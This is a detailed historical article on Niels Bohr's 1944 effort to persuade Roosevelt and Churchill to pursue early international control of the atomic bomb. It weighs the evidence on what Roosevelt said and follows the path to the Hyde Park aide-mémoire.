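# Niels Bohr's meeting with Franklin Roosevelt on 26 August 1944

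## How Bohr's proposal reached Roosevelt, October 1943 to July 1944

On 26 August 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met President Franklin Roosevelt at the White House and urged him to tell the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, about the atomic bomb before anyone used it. The United States was then building the first bombs in a secret programme, the Manhattan Project, with help from British and Canadian scientists. Bohr wanted the wartime allies to start talking early about international control, an agreement among states that would use inspection or shared management to keep any of them from making atomic weapons on its own.

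Bohr left the meeting believing that Roosevelt agreed with him. Less than four weeks later Roosevelt and the British Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, initialled a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in which they rejected international control and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Historians still disagree about what Roosevelt meant in August. The meeting took most of a year to arrange, and Bohr had a good deal of official help.

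### Bohr joins the project

Bohr had made his name with a quantum theory of the atom in 1913. Between the wars his institute in Copenhagen drew physicists from many countries, and he had close friends among the Russians. Early in 1943, with Denmark under German occupation, he turned down a secret invitation to work in Britain. In *Niels Bohr’s mission for an ‘open world’*, Aaserud attributes the refusal to Bohr's belief that nobody could build an atomic bomb before the war ended. At the end of September he had to flee, as did thousands of Danes of Jewish descent. He crossed to Sweden in a small boat, and early in October the Royal Air Force flew him to England in the bomb bay of an unarmed Mosquito. In London he learned how far work on the bomb had gone, realized he had misjudged it, and joined the British team on the project.

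Less than two months earlier, on 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had signed the *Quebec Agreement*, a secret pact that set the terms of their countries' partnership on Tube Alloys, the British code name for atomic bomb work. They promised never to use the bomb against each other and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. They also promised not to "communicate any information about Tube Alloys to third parties except by mutual consent". The Soviet Union was a third party, so neither leader could approach Stalin about the bomb without the other's consent, and anyone with a proposal like Bohr's had to win over both.

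In London Bohr talked at length with Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who ran Tube Alloys and had studied the chemistry of uranium as a young man. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, argues from the British archives that Anderson prompted Bohr to think about international control, not the other way round. His evidence is a letter of 16 February 1944 in which Bohr told Anderson that such problems had been "continually" in his mind since Anderson had confided his own concern. The letter is weak evidence of who had the idea first, because a courteous man writing to a minister would probably have put it that way in any case.

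Hymans's account of what the officials did next is better supported. In January 1944 the British embassy in Washington assured London that Bohr would let the ambassador, Lord Halifax, guide him in everything. Halifax reported in February that he and his deputy, Sir Ronald Campbell, had "had to do a lot of work with B" before they could follow his thinking. Bohr believed in his cause, but several senior British officials had also taken it up, and they decided when he should speak and to whom. The usual picture of him as a lone scientist approaching powerful people therefore needs correcting.

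### What Bohr proposed

Bohr set out his argument most fully in the July memorandum, dated 3 July 1944, which he wrote for Roosevelt to read before they met. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes its political passages, which are hard to follow. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and knew Bohr well, restated the case "rather baldly" in a 1964 talk because even wise men had failed to understand what Bohr was talking about. The text of that talk, edited by Meade in *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), is the best guide to the memorandum.

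Bohr started from the physics. Scientists had worked out the principles of nuclear energy openly before the war, and Bohr (1944), in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, called them "common knowledge to physicists all over the world". The remaining secrets were mostly in the engineering, which was getting easier. He wrote in July that the enterprise had turned out "far smaller than might have been anticipated", and the people working on it kept finding simpler ways to make the active materials and strengthen their effects. Other industrial countries could therefore follow. Oppenheimer remembered Bohr expecting that work that looked formidable in 1943 would look less hard in 1953 or 1963. An American or Anglo-American atomic monopoly could only be temporary, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

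Bohr also did not expect the alliance against Germany to outlast the war by itself. After the enemy's surrender, he wrote, the victors might face "grave causes of disagreement due to conflicting attitudes towards social and economic problems". Those disagreements would become far more dangerous if one of them held a secret weapon and another was racing to match it. "A perpetual menace to human security" might then outweigh any temporary advantage the bomb brought.

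An ordinary treaty would not prevent such a race, since a government could sign it and keep working in secret. Bohr thought that the allies would have to open their laboratories, factories and even military preparations to one another. He granted that no government would concede so much without a guarantee of common security in return. But he saw the need for that degree of trust as an opportunity, where most people would have seen an objection. He argued that the bomb would "necessitate" a new approach to relations between states and, because the need for confidence was so urgent, should also "facilitate" one. He had written almost the same sentence in his February letter to Anderson.

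Bohr's proposal depended on timing. In the summer of 1944 the Soviet Union was still an ally, its people had suffered invasion and occupation, and the bomb was unfinished, so the side with the lead could raise the subject as a friend. Bohr warned that waiting until the weapon was complete might waste this chance, and in March 1945 he wrote more bluntly that a late approach could look like "an attempt at coercion". He argued that an early approach would also serve as a test, because the powers could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede. He said little about what to do if Stalin refused, because he thought there were good reasons to expect a welcome.

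The passages that Bohr published name neither Stalin nor the Soviet Union. He wrote of "powers" and "partners", and a hurried reader could miss the practical request. Oppenheimer was certain that Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone authorized to speak for him, to talk privately to Stalin or Stalin's representative. Bohr also suggested that scientists of different nations who knew one another might make a first "non-committal contact", which was bound to worry security officers more than physicists.

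Bohr proposed an opening conversation with the Russians that required neither an exchange of information about the bomb nor inspection. Both belonged to the eventual agreement, and he did not propose to give the Russians the bomb's design. He did not ask Roosevelt to announce the project publicly, and Oppenheimer was emphatic that any public statement was to come only after the governments had reached an understanding. Nor did Bohr ask Roosevelt to forgo using the bomb. His initiative was to go ahead without "impeding the importance of the project for immediate military objectives". Later writers have sometimes overstated the proposal. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), for example, describes Bohr as urging "open sharing" of the technology with all nations.

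The obvious objection to Bohr's plan is that Stalin was unlikely to accept it. Oppenheimer, though sympathetic, said he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope" for it. By Oppenheimer's account, Bohr knew that an open world would go against the character of the Soviet state. He hoped that an offer of scientific and industrial cooperation, made early enough, would change the Soviet leaders' situation and therefore their decisions. Nobody could know whether this would work without making the offer. How much harm the attempt could have done depends largely on how much the Russians already knew.

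### Frankfurter takes the case to the President

Bohr had no standing to ask for an appointment with Roosevelt, but he knew Felix Frankfurter, a justice of the US Supreme Court and an old friend of the President. Frankfurter had no clearance for atomic secrets but had learned that the project existed. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's scientific adviser, later traced the leak to a man who had tried to see the President but reached only his wife. Once Frankfurter had shown that he knew about the project, Bohr told him what he feared would follow the war. Frankfurter was impressed and took Bohr's argument to the White House.

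*Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975) gives Frankfurter's version of the conversation, taken from a letter he wrote to Halifax on 18 April 1945, about a year after the conversation and six days after Roosevelt's death. According to the letter, Frankfurter and Roosevelt talked for an hour and a half. Roosevelt said that the problem of the bomb "worried him to death", and he authorised Frankfurter to let Bohr tell "our friends in London" that the President was most eager to explore proper safeguards.

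Bohr's letter to Churchill of 22 May 1944 gives some support to Frankfurter's 1945 account. Bohr wrote that "the President's friend", Frankfurter, had entrusted him with a message that Roosevelt was deeply occupied with the consequences of the project and hoped to find, together with Churchill, a way of handling them for the good of mankind. Frankfurter therefore did not invent the message in 1945, but because Bohr knew of it only through him, the letter cannot establish what Roosevelt actually said.

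Roosevelt's own account was cooler. On 22 September 1944 he told a small group at the White House that Frankfurter had come to him, very worried, "a few weeks ago". Bush (1944) noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that Roosevelt had "apparently professed ignorance" of the subject and, as far as Bush could tell, had told Frankfurter nothing new. The two accounts may describe different visits, since Frankfurter seems to have discussed the bomb with Roosevelt twice more that summer. Roosevelt also had reason to be guarded in September. Churchill's scientific adviser was in the room, and Roosevelt was asking how Frankfurter knew about the project. It would have been awkward to add that he had once discussed it with Frankfurter for ninety minutes and sent a message to London. Frankfurter's account of the first conversation is probably right in substance, if only because Bohr and the British acted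 on it at once, but his exact phrases are less reliable because he recalled them a year later.

The date of the conversation is also uncertain. Bernstein puts it in April 1944, and other writers put it in February or March. In the version of his lectures published in The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer said only "early in 1944", but he placed it at about the time of Anderson's first approach to Churchill, on 21 March. Bohr left for England with the message in April. Late March or the first days of April would fit this evidence, though nothing proves it.

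### London, April and May 1944

Anderson had meanwhile tried to persuade Churchill directly. In his paper of 21 March he told the Prime Minister that in the long run the world could have either international control or an arms race between the Soviet Union and the Anglo-American powers. He asked Churchill to inform the War Cabinet, the service ministers and the Chiefs of Staff, and to let the Foreign Secretary organise a study. He also cautiously raised inviting the Russians to help shape a scheme "in the near future". Churchill refused, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside the request to tell more people. Anderson tried again in April, was refused again, and then decided to send Bohr to see Churchill.

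Bohr first had to deal with a letter from Peter Kapitza, which the Soviet embassy in London was holding for him. Kapitza was a Russian physicist who had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years until the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning there in 1934. He had heard of Bohr's escape to Sweden and invited him to work in Russia, where he would be among friends. Aaserud reports that Bohr and the British Secret Service agreed that this might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project. They wrote the reply together. In it, Bohr thanked Kapitza warmly, declined for the present, and explained his stay in Britain and America as preparation for scientific cooperation after the war.

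Kapitza's son, in an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH, likewise remembered that the letter had reached Bohr with the full knowledge of the British. So Bohr had not hidden the correspondence from them, though it would count against him in September. He took the letter as a sign that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems. This was plausible, but a friendly invitation to a famous refugee was weak evidence for it. If Bohr was right, not telling the Russians about the bomb offered less protection than Churchill supposed.

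Anderson's circle asked Jan Smuts, the South African leader, whom Churchill trusted, and Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, to help get Bohr a meeting at 10 Downing Street. Both wrote to Churchill. Dale also wrote privately to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, that he dreaded the effect of Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper". He wanted Bohr to prepare a short, clear summary for Cherwell to give Churchill before the meeting.

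Bohr and Cherwell met Churchill for half an hour on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Hymans sees Cherwell's presence as a signal to Churchill that Bohr was not speaking only for himself, while Oppenheimer complained that Cherwell had done nothing to prepare the Prime Minister. Churchill spent much of the time talking to Cherwell about other things, and Bohr never managed to lay out his case. When Bohr asked at the end whether he might write instead, Churchill replied that he would be honoured to have a letter, "but not about politics". Bohr said afterwards, "He scolded us like two schoolboys."

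In his letter of 22 May, Bohr tried to respect the ban and get round it at the same time. He mostly described the laboratories and the good relations between British and American colleagues, but then remarked that the work was proving easier than expected, and that this had a bearing on any future competition and on the problem of control. He left the judgement to the statesmen. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

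Churchill had already turned Bohr away by the time Roosevelt received him, but some popular accounts reverse the order of the two meetings. Byers says that Roosevelt listened to Bohr first and suggested finding out what Churchill thought, and that Bohr then went to London. Kapitza's son told much the same story. The mistake is easy to understand, because Bohr did arrive in London with a message from Roosevelt. But Frankfurter had passed it to him, and Bohr did not speak with the President himself until three months later.

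### The July memorandum

In June Anderson asked Churchill to at least discuss "the post-war problem" with Roosevelt when they next met, and this time Churchill agreed. That did not mean he was open to persuasion, and Anderson's group now hoped that Roosevelt himself would press the question. According to Hymans, they therefore left Bohr free to seek the meeting with Roosevelt that he had wanted since January. They did so without the knowledge of Churchill, who kept control of atomic policy himself.

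Frankfurter encouraged Bohr to write down his views, and Bohr, by now back in the United States, set aside everything else to do it. He dated the memorandum 3 July. Frankfurter sent it to Roosevelt on 10 July with a covering letter that, as Bernstein notes, summarised the argument. This was sensible, because Bohr's prose was hard to follow. Five days later Campbell cabled Anderson from Washington that things had reached "a slightly less delicate stage", now that "the friend's friend", meaning Roosevelt, was fully informed. Campbell wondered whether this might help in London.

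## The conversation of 26 August and the evidence for it

Bohr went to the White House on 26 August 1944. Frankfurter had arranged the appointment and had sent Roosevelt the July memorandum more than six weeks earlier. According to Bernstein, Bohr warned the President against hiding the bomb from the Soviet Union and trying to keep an atomic monopoly, and urged international control. At the end Roosevelt indicated that he agreed, and Bohr left happy, believing he had changed policy.

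Bernstein's source for this is a chapter by Bohr's son Aage, a young physicist who accompanied his father in America. No official minute is known, and Bernstein, who used the Roosevelt library and the government's atomic files, cites none. That is not surprising, since the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on Roosevelt's talks with Churchill at Hyde Park that September says that he made no minutes of them, "as was his custom". The department's *Editorial note* on the Quebec conference a few days earlier has to rely on memoranda that Bush wrote afterwards for what the two leaders said there about atomic energy. The evidence for Bohr's meeting is similar, consisting of one letter, one memorandum by a man who was not there, and some recollections from much later.

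### Bohr's letter of 7 September

The earliest evidence is the letter Bohr wrote to Roosevelt in September, twelve days after they met. Its English text appeared in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), a feature in a Soviet physics journal. The editors of the English edition obtained the original wording from the Library of Congress.

In his letter to Roosevelt, Bohr thanked him for receiving him, for "talking with me of your concern about the great and urgent problems" that physics had created, and for "the wish you expressed to see me again at some later occasion". These thanks are useful evidence because Roosevelt would have noticed anything invented. Roosevelt therefore probably spoke about the dangers of the bomb himself and said he would like another meeting.

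Bohr also wrote that he had put before the President some "considerations concerning the technical aspects" of the project, especially as they affected control and possible competition from other countries. He returned to the competition in the letter, writing that several countries had begun work and that any leaked news of American success, "however scanty", had probably made them try harder. He added a point about Germany that does not appear in the passages he later published from the July memorandum. The Germans could probably no longer produce a weapon in time to use it, but after their defeat their experts and experience would presumably become available "in equal measure for the great victorious nations", which included the Soviet Union, though Bohr did not name it.

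He then returned to an idea from July, that scientists who had worked together before the war might help to open the subject. He now wrote that their personal connections might convey "with entire regard to security" how much was at stake, and so prepare the way for cooperation on control. In the talk edited by Meade, Oppenheimer said that this note "may have had unhappy consequences". Bohr had told the President that news of the project might already have leaked, and two paragraphs later he proposed that physicists talk to their old colleagues abroad. He meant that they should discuss the bomb's consequences and not its design, but a reader worried about secrecy could easily have missed the distinction.

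In his letter of thanks, Bohr did not mention Stalin, Churchill or the coming conference at Quebec. This omission is weak evidence of what Roosevelt said, since Bohr was discreet, the project was secret, and he may have thought it presumptuous to put a President's promises on paper. Still, he argued the case for control again, which he had little need to do if Roosevelt had firmly promised to approach Stalin. He seems to have thought the President was sympathetic and to have wanted to keep him so.

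The Soviet editors' introduction to the letter says that Roosevelt had given Bohr "a promise of support" and had told him that the two leaders would discuss the problem when they met. The editors were writing four decades later and give no source for the promise. They also say that Bohr and Roosevelt talked in the spring of 1944, but it was Frankfurter who talked to the President then. Their introduction is useful for the history of the text but adds no evidence of what Roosevelt said.

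### Was there a second letter?

In a footnote, Bernstein cites a letter from Bohr to Roosevelt, dated 7 September and kept among Oppenheimer's papers. He writes that Bohr "again urged Roosevelt to approach the Soviets" in this letter, and quotes the words "the present moment [is] most favorable". The printed letter has the same date and its original is in the same collection, but it contains neither the phrase nor any explicit request to approach the Soviets.

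A second paper or an earlier draft would explain the difference, and two sources may refer to one. Oppenheimer spoke of a "supplementary note" that Bohr wrote after seeing the President, but what he described in it, the close relations among scientists and the help they might give the statesmen, matches the printed letter, so he probably meant that letter. The other source is the American Institute of Physics' catalogue entry *Niels Bohr letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt, 1944*. Its summary mentions post-war problems between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Bohr did not name in the printed version. The cataloguer may have seen a different text, or may simply have spelled out what Bohr left implicit.

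A slip in Bernstein's notes seems more likely than either. He cites the July memorandum in the same footnote and from the same papers. In that memorandum, Bohr began a sentence with "The present moment" and, a few paragraphs later, wrote of "a most favourable opportunity" for the side in the lead to act early. Bernstein could easily have combined the two phrases. But a lost draft remains possible until someone compares the papers in Oppenheimer's box 34.

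The disputed words are Bohr's own plea, so whether they are genuine does not establish what Roosevelt promised. If they are genuine, they are slight evidence against a firm commitment, because Bohr would have been urging Roosevelt on 7 September to do what Roosevelt had supposedly agreed to on 26 August.

### What Roosevelt told Bush

Roosevelt's only known description of the meeting comes from the White House conference of 22 September, which Bush wrote up the same day. According to Bush, Roosevelt said that Frankfurter had insisted he see Bohr, who had "some very striking ideas", and that he "had seen Bohr for a short time and listened to him". Bush recorded no agreement with Bohr or promise to him.

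This is early evidence, but Roosevelt had the same reasons to be guarded about Bohr as about Frankfurter. He was asking whether Bohr could be trusted, so he was unlikely to volunteer that he had encouraged him. The claim that Roosevelt only listened also cannot be quite right, since Bohr thanked him twelve days later for talking about his concern.

Bush is a poor source for what Bohr had proposed. He believed that Bohr's ideas centered on immediate disclosure of the bomb, its use as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by joint British and American control of it. The last of these is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) the following day, Bush told his deputy, James Conant, that Roosevelt had also asked whether the United States should actually use the bomb against Japan or only threaten to, a question Bush had previously left out. He connected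 it with "Bohr's apparent urging that a threat be employed against Germany".

Neither the September letter nor the passages Bohr published from the July memorandum contain such a threat, and in the letter he treated the danger of a German bomb as nearly over. Bush may have garbled Lord Cherwell's summary of what Bohr had told Churchill in May, which came up at the same conference. The idea could also have come from Roosevelt, in which case the President had misunderstood part of what Bohr told him in August, and any agreement he expressed means less. Bush hedged with "I believe" and "apparent", so it is hard to tell which happened.

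### What Bohr's friends and his son remembered

Bohr first mentioned the meeting publicly six years later, in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*. He described the meeting as "a long conversation which he granted me in August 1944" and said the July memorandum had been its basis. He quoted the memorandum at length but reported nothing Roosevelt had said, although Roosevelt was dead and the bomb was no longer a secret.

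Oppenheimer noticed the same reserve. In his 1964 talk he said he knew that Bohr had been "enormously encouraged" after the meeting, but that Bohr "has never quoted anything that the President said". Oppenheimer's account is therefore good evidence of Bohr's mood, but it provides no evidence of what was said to encourage him.

The physicist John Wheeler, who had worked out the theory of nuclear fission with Bohr in 1939, recalled in *Niels Bohr, the Man* (1985) that he walked along Connecticut Avenue in Washington with Bohr and Aage a few days after the meeting. According to Wheeler, Bohr wondered aloud how someone like him could speak about such things to the leader of a country at war, then added, "But I put it simply to him as man to man". Wheeler published this memory four decades later, and it too concerns only Bohr's side of the conversation.

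Nearly all the evidence for what Roosevelt said comes from Bohr's son Aage. His 1967 chapter, *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons*, is the English version of an account that first appeared in 1964, according to the Niels Bohr Archive. Niels Bohr had died in 1962 and could not correct it. *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*, an online essay by johnw, paraphrases what Aage reported. According to this paraphrase, Roosevelt seemed taken with Bohr's ideas and thought Stalin was a realist. He told Bohr not to be discouraged by Churchill, who often took a hard position at first and changed his mind later. Aaserud, who directed the Niels Bohr Archive, writes that Roosevelt expressed strong appreciation and promised to take the ideas to Churchill at Quebec, but does not mention a promise to approach Stalin.

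Aage's account calls for caution because he was a loyal son writing about twenty years after the event, when everyone knew that his father's effort had failed and many people wished it had succeeded. But Oppenheimer called him his father's companion and confidant throughout those years, and Bohr may well have told him what he would not repeat to colleagues. The remark about Churchill is also believable, since Churchill had treated Bohr badly in May and a friendly President would say something like this to a man still hurt by it. However, no earlier document confirms the remark.

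### How long they talked, and whether Aage was there

According to the essay by johnw, the conversation lasted an hour and a half, which is hard to reconcile with Roosevelt's "short time". Bohr, Oppenheimer and Wheeler all called it long, but Oppenheimer and Wheeler can only have known what Bohr or his son told them, so the three accounts are not independent.

The figure of an hour and a half is also somewhat doubtful. Frankfurter's first talk with Roosevelt about the bomb lasted that long, and so, by Bush's estimate, did the White House conference of 22 September. A later writer could easily have attached the number to the wrong meeting. Bohr's "long" is still more credible than Roosevelt's "short", because Roosevelt had a motive to play the meeting down in front of Cherwell and Bohr had little reason to exaggerate its length in 1950. The President's appointment log might settle the matter,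 if anyone recorded such a secret visit.

The same essay places Aage at the meeting, which is doubtful. Bohr thanked Roosevelt for "receiving me and talking with me", and in 1950 he again wrote of a conversation granted to "me". Bush, Oppenheimer and Bernstein mention no third person. The phrase "man to man", if Wheeler remembered it correctly, also suggests that the two were alone, though Bohr may have meant only that he had spoken plainly. Aage could still have been present without speaking, but he more likely heard about the conversation from his father soon afterwards, when he was twenty-two. If so, the fullest account of what Roosevelt said is second-hand and reflects what Bohr took him to mean.

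### What Roosevelt probably said

Roosevelt showed interest in Bohr's argument, and this is as certain as anything about the meeting. Bohr thanked him for it in writing within two weeks, and Bohr's high spirits afterwards would be hard to explain if the President had listened without interest. Roosevelt probably also said he agreed, at least in general terms.

Roosevelt probably also said that he would talk to Churchill. Neither the September letter nor Bush's memorandum confirms this, but Aaserud reports it, and the two leaders were about to meet. It would have been an easy promise to make, since it did not commit Roosevelt to taking Bohr's side. It would also explain why he spoke of seeing Bohr again.

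The evidence for a commitment to approach Stalin is much weaker. When Roosevelt called Stalin a realist, he was guessing how Stalin might respond, which did not commit him to finding out. Under the Quebec Agreement he could not tell Stalin about the bomb without Churchill's consent, so even if he was wholly persuaded, he could have offered only to try to win Churchill over. Bohr seems to have thought Roosevelt was offering more. If Roosevelt did assure him that Churchill usually came round, Bohr had some excuse for thinking Churchill would eventually consent, although his own meeting with Churchill in May gave him reason to doubt this.

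## From encouragement to rejection, September 1944 to April 1945

After his conference with Roosevelt at Quebec in September 1944, Churchill spent two days at the president's home in Hyde Park before sailing for England. There they initialled the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, a note of three short clauses about the bomb. Bohr had sent Roosevelt his hopeful September letter less than a fortnight earlier.

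### What the leaders agreed at Hyde Park

The full text appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). In the first clause, the leaders rejected the idea that "the world should be informed" about the project as a step towards international control. Bohr had never suggested this, since he first wanted a private approach to Stalin. In the 1964 talk edited by Meade, Oppenheimer said that Bohr "did not want to tell the world about anything", and he blamed the clause on "a substantial if not total misunderstanding". The mistake persists in Kimball's *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (2007), which describes Bohr pleading with both leaders to disclose the secret to the world.

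But the misunderstanding probably made little difference. Roosevelt and Churchill correctly understood that Bohr wanted an international agreement, and they said the matter should remain "of the utmost secrecy", which ruled out telling Stalin privately as well as making a public announcement. Churchill, at least, had already rejected something close to Bohr's real proposal when Anderson put it to him in March.

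The first clause also dealt with Japan. When a bomb was ready, the two countries "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use it on Japan, and they were to tell the Japanese that they would repeat the bombardment until Japan surrendered. This wording suggests that the leaders meant to give the warning after the first bomb had fallen. "Might perhaps" left the decision open. Kimball thinks that the mature consideration never took place.

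In the second clause they promised that full collaboration between their countries, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This was a considerable gain for Britain. The *Quebec Agreement* had let the President decide what commercial advantages the British would get after the war. Now Roosevelt had promised them a full share, and on paper he could not end the arrangement without their consent. Churchill had wanted something like this for months. On 27 May 1944, eleven days after his unhappy meeting with Bohr, he told Cherwell in a minute quoted by Kimball that "our association with the United States must be permanent".

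In the third clause, the leaders called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he was "responsible for no leakage of information particularly to the Russians".

The correct date is probably 19 September. The British copy, which the U.S. State Department printed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, has 18 September in its heading, and Roosevelt's copy has "18. 9" under Churchill's initials. However, Churchill's private secretary, John Martin, who was at Hyde Park, wrote "actually 19th" in the margin of the British copy. The State Department's summary of the memoirs of Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, also lists the atomic discussion after a lunch on the 19th, and the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* gives the same date.

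Nobody is known to have taken minutes, so it is hard to tell which leader proposed what. The spelling "enquiries" and the British code name suggest that Churchill's side drafted the note, though the code name is weak evidence because the Quebec Agreement also used it. Churchill had reason to want a written record. By Kimball's account, he and Roosevelt had agreed at Hyde Park in June 1942 to share atomic research without restriction, but put nothing on paper. The Americans in charge of the project could then be unaware of the agreement, or pretend to be.

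### Churchill's note to Cherwell

On 20 September, the day after he left Hyde Park, Churchill wrote to Cherwell about Bohr. He asked how Bohr had become involved and called him a great advocate of publicity. He complained that Bohr had made an unauthorised disclosure to Frankfurter and was corresponding with a Russian professor who wanted him to visit. He wanted Bohr locked up, or at least warned that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, published the note in 1964.

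The charge about publicity was wrong. The first clause of the aide-mémoire contains the same mistake, which is some reason to think that the clause reflects Churchill's idea of Bohr more than Roosevelt's. The charge about Frankfurter was half true at best, because Frankfurter had known of the project before Bohr discussed it with him. But Churchill also wrote that Frankfurter had startled the President with his knowledge, which Churchill had presumably heard from Roosevelt. If so, Roosevelt supplied part of the case against Bohr. The Russian professor was Kapitza, and the British Secret Service had helped Bohr write his reply.

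According to Oppenheimer, Bohr's British colleagues were sure the accusations were "all nonsense", and Bohr was "as you might say, cleared". He was never confined, and he went on working with the project. But Oppenheimer thought the affair ended Bohr's communication with the President and badly hampered his dealings with the American government.

### The White House conference of 22 September

Three days after the aide-mémoire, Roosevelt called Bush to the White House without telling him the subject. Leahy and Cherwell also attended. According to Martin's note on the British copy, Leahy had been given a copy of the aide-mémoire for Cherwell, so Bush was probably the only one there who did not know what the leaders had agreed.

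Roosevelt was, as Bush put it, "very much disturbed in regard to security". He asked how much Bohr had been told about the project, whether he was trusted, and how Frankfurter had learned of it. Cherwell recounted Bohr's escape from Denmark. Bush described how carefully officials had checked Bohr's discretion before showing him parts of the work. Both men said that Bohr was an important physicist who had contributed to the project and brought useful information about Germany. It also came out that the Russians had invited him and he had declined. The discussion was in effect the enquiry that the third clause called for, and its outcome was favourable to Bohr.

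The question about Frankfurter is odd, since Roosevelt had already discussed the bomb with him. When Bush mentioned the man he had traced the leak to, Roosevelt interrupted, "Yes, he saw my wife". So Roosevelt remembered the man, and may have wanted to find out how much further the leak had gone. But Bush left unaware that Roosevelt and Frankfurter had talked about the bomb months before.

It also mattered that Bush mistakenly thought Bohr wanted joint British and American control of the bomb. Bush considered that policy dangerous, and at this meeting he heard something very like it from Roosevelt. Nothing in Bush's memoranda suggests he realised that Bohr agreed with him.

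Roosevelt favoured a complete interchange with the British after the war, apparently on the basis that the two countries would use the results "jointly or not at all". He talked about the need to keep the British Empire strong and how to do it. Bush believed that such a close partnership, formed without considering the rest of the world, might lead to "a very undesirable relationship indeed" with Russia. He could not say so in front of Cherwell, but he did say that scientists would publish freely once the war was over and that he hoped the Russians would take part.

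He also told Roosevelt that there should be "a full disclosure of almost all aspects" of the project when the war ended or the bomb was used, and that he was helping to prepare for a public statement. Roosevelt said he was glad. He may have thought the secrecy agreed at Hyde Park would last only until then, although the aide-mémoire sets no such limit. He also did not treat the use of the bomb against Japan as settled. When he asked whether a threat might be enough, Bush advised against any threat that the country could not carry out and said the question could wait. Roosevelt agreed. The partnership with Britain was the only matter in the aide-mémoire on which he seemed to have made up his mind.

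### Policy without advisers

Bush was much less worried about Bohr than about how Roosevelt was making policy. The next morning he visited General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project. They agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret work and had probably discussed only well-known physics with Frankfurter. Groves was strict about security, so his opinion carries some weight.

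Bush then saw Harvey Bundy, an assistant to Secretary of War Henry Stimson. As he recorded in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* of 23 September, he told Bundy that the situation was "highly dangerous". Bundy thought it extraordinary that the President had discussed postwar relations with Britain without consulting the people who had studied the subject. They recalled that Roosevelt had done almost the same thing in 1943. Before the Quebec Agreement, Bush had advised him on the wartime exchange of information but had expressly left the political and postwar points to others. Bush now suspected that nobody had fully advised the President on those points.

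Bush did not claim this role for himself. He and Conant were technical advisers, and Roosevelt had never asked them about foreign policy. Bush thought the President's normal advisers should insist on being heard, "even if it is not called for".

On 25 September Bush raised his concerns with Stimson, who was just as disturbed but had little hope of changing anything. Stimson described several recent occasions on which Roosevelt had negotiated with little regard for his American advisers. He doubted that anyone could hold the President's attention long enough "to get to the bottom of the subject". Stimson was also overburdened, and Bush did not think he had the time or strength to work out a policy.

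Bush set out his own argument in his second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, written that day. Roosevelt evidently thought that he and Churchill could keep the bomb to themselves and use it to control the peace of the world. Bush feared that this would drive the Russians to make "extraordinary efforts" in secret, and might lead to a clash, "say 20 years from now". If all countries exchanged their scientific work freely, he argued, there would be less danger of a secret race, and an international agreement on control might have some hope of success. He thought the government certainly ought to explore such an agreement, and Stimson agreed completely. Less than a week after Roosevelt had initialled the aide-mémoire, two of his senior officials wanted a serious study of the idea he had rejected.

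Stimson felt that they should try to reach the President, even if only to complete the record. Bush offered to draft a short statement with Conant, and Stimson "grasped at this". Bush and Conant finished it on 30 September. Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, quotes their description of free scientific interchange as "a great step forward in removing some of the dangers to civilization".

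Bush had hoped that such a paper might at least make Roosevelt pause, but there is no sign that it did that autumn. Stimson recorded in his diary that on 15 March 1945 he described two schools of thought to Roosevelt. One wanted those who already controlled the project to keep it secret and closely held, and the other wanted international control. He told Roosevelt, who died four weeks later, that they had to settle the matter before using the first bomb.

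### The missing copy

Bush's September memoranda mention talks between Roosevelt and Churchill, which Bush placed at Quebec, but no signed or initialled paper. Bush and Stimson seem to have known roughly what Roosevelt was thinking, but not that he had committed himself in writing.

American officials working on the project had to deal with the document only after Roosevelt's death. When the British brought it up in June 1945, nobody in Washington could find the President's copy, so Stimson had to ask Anderson for the text. The missing copy later turned up among naval papers, apparently because whoever filed it did not know what Tube Alloys meant. The Air Ministry photographed the British copy, an officer flew the photograph to the Potsdam conference, and Churchill sent it to Stimson on 18 July, two days after the first atomic bomb test. When the State Department published this version in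 1960, it replaced the clause about Bohr with a row of dots.

### What stood in Bohr's way

Churchill's opposition is the best-documented obstacle, and the Quebec Agreement effectively gave him a veto. There is no record that Roosevelt tried to change Churchill's mind or get round the agreement.

The leaders' insistence on secrecy and their suspicion of Bohr are equally well documented, though the suspicion made little sense. According to Kimball, Roosevelt had known since September 1943 at the latest that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. A year later he worried that Bohr might give away a secret that Moscow already knew existed. Bohr might still have leaked technical details, but the men who knew his work thought this unlikely.

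Bush's memoranda clearly show that Roosevelt lacked proper advice, but the effect can only be guessed at. A good paper on international control, delivered before the Quebec conference, might have made him more careful about what he initialled, or he might not have read it. Churchill had received such a paper from Anderson in March and dismissed it.

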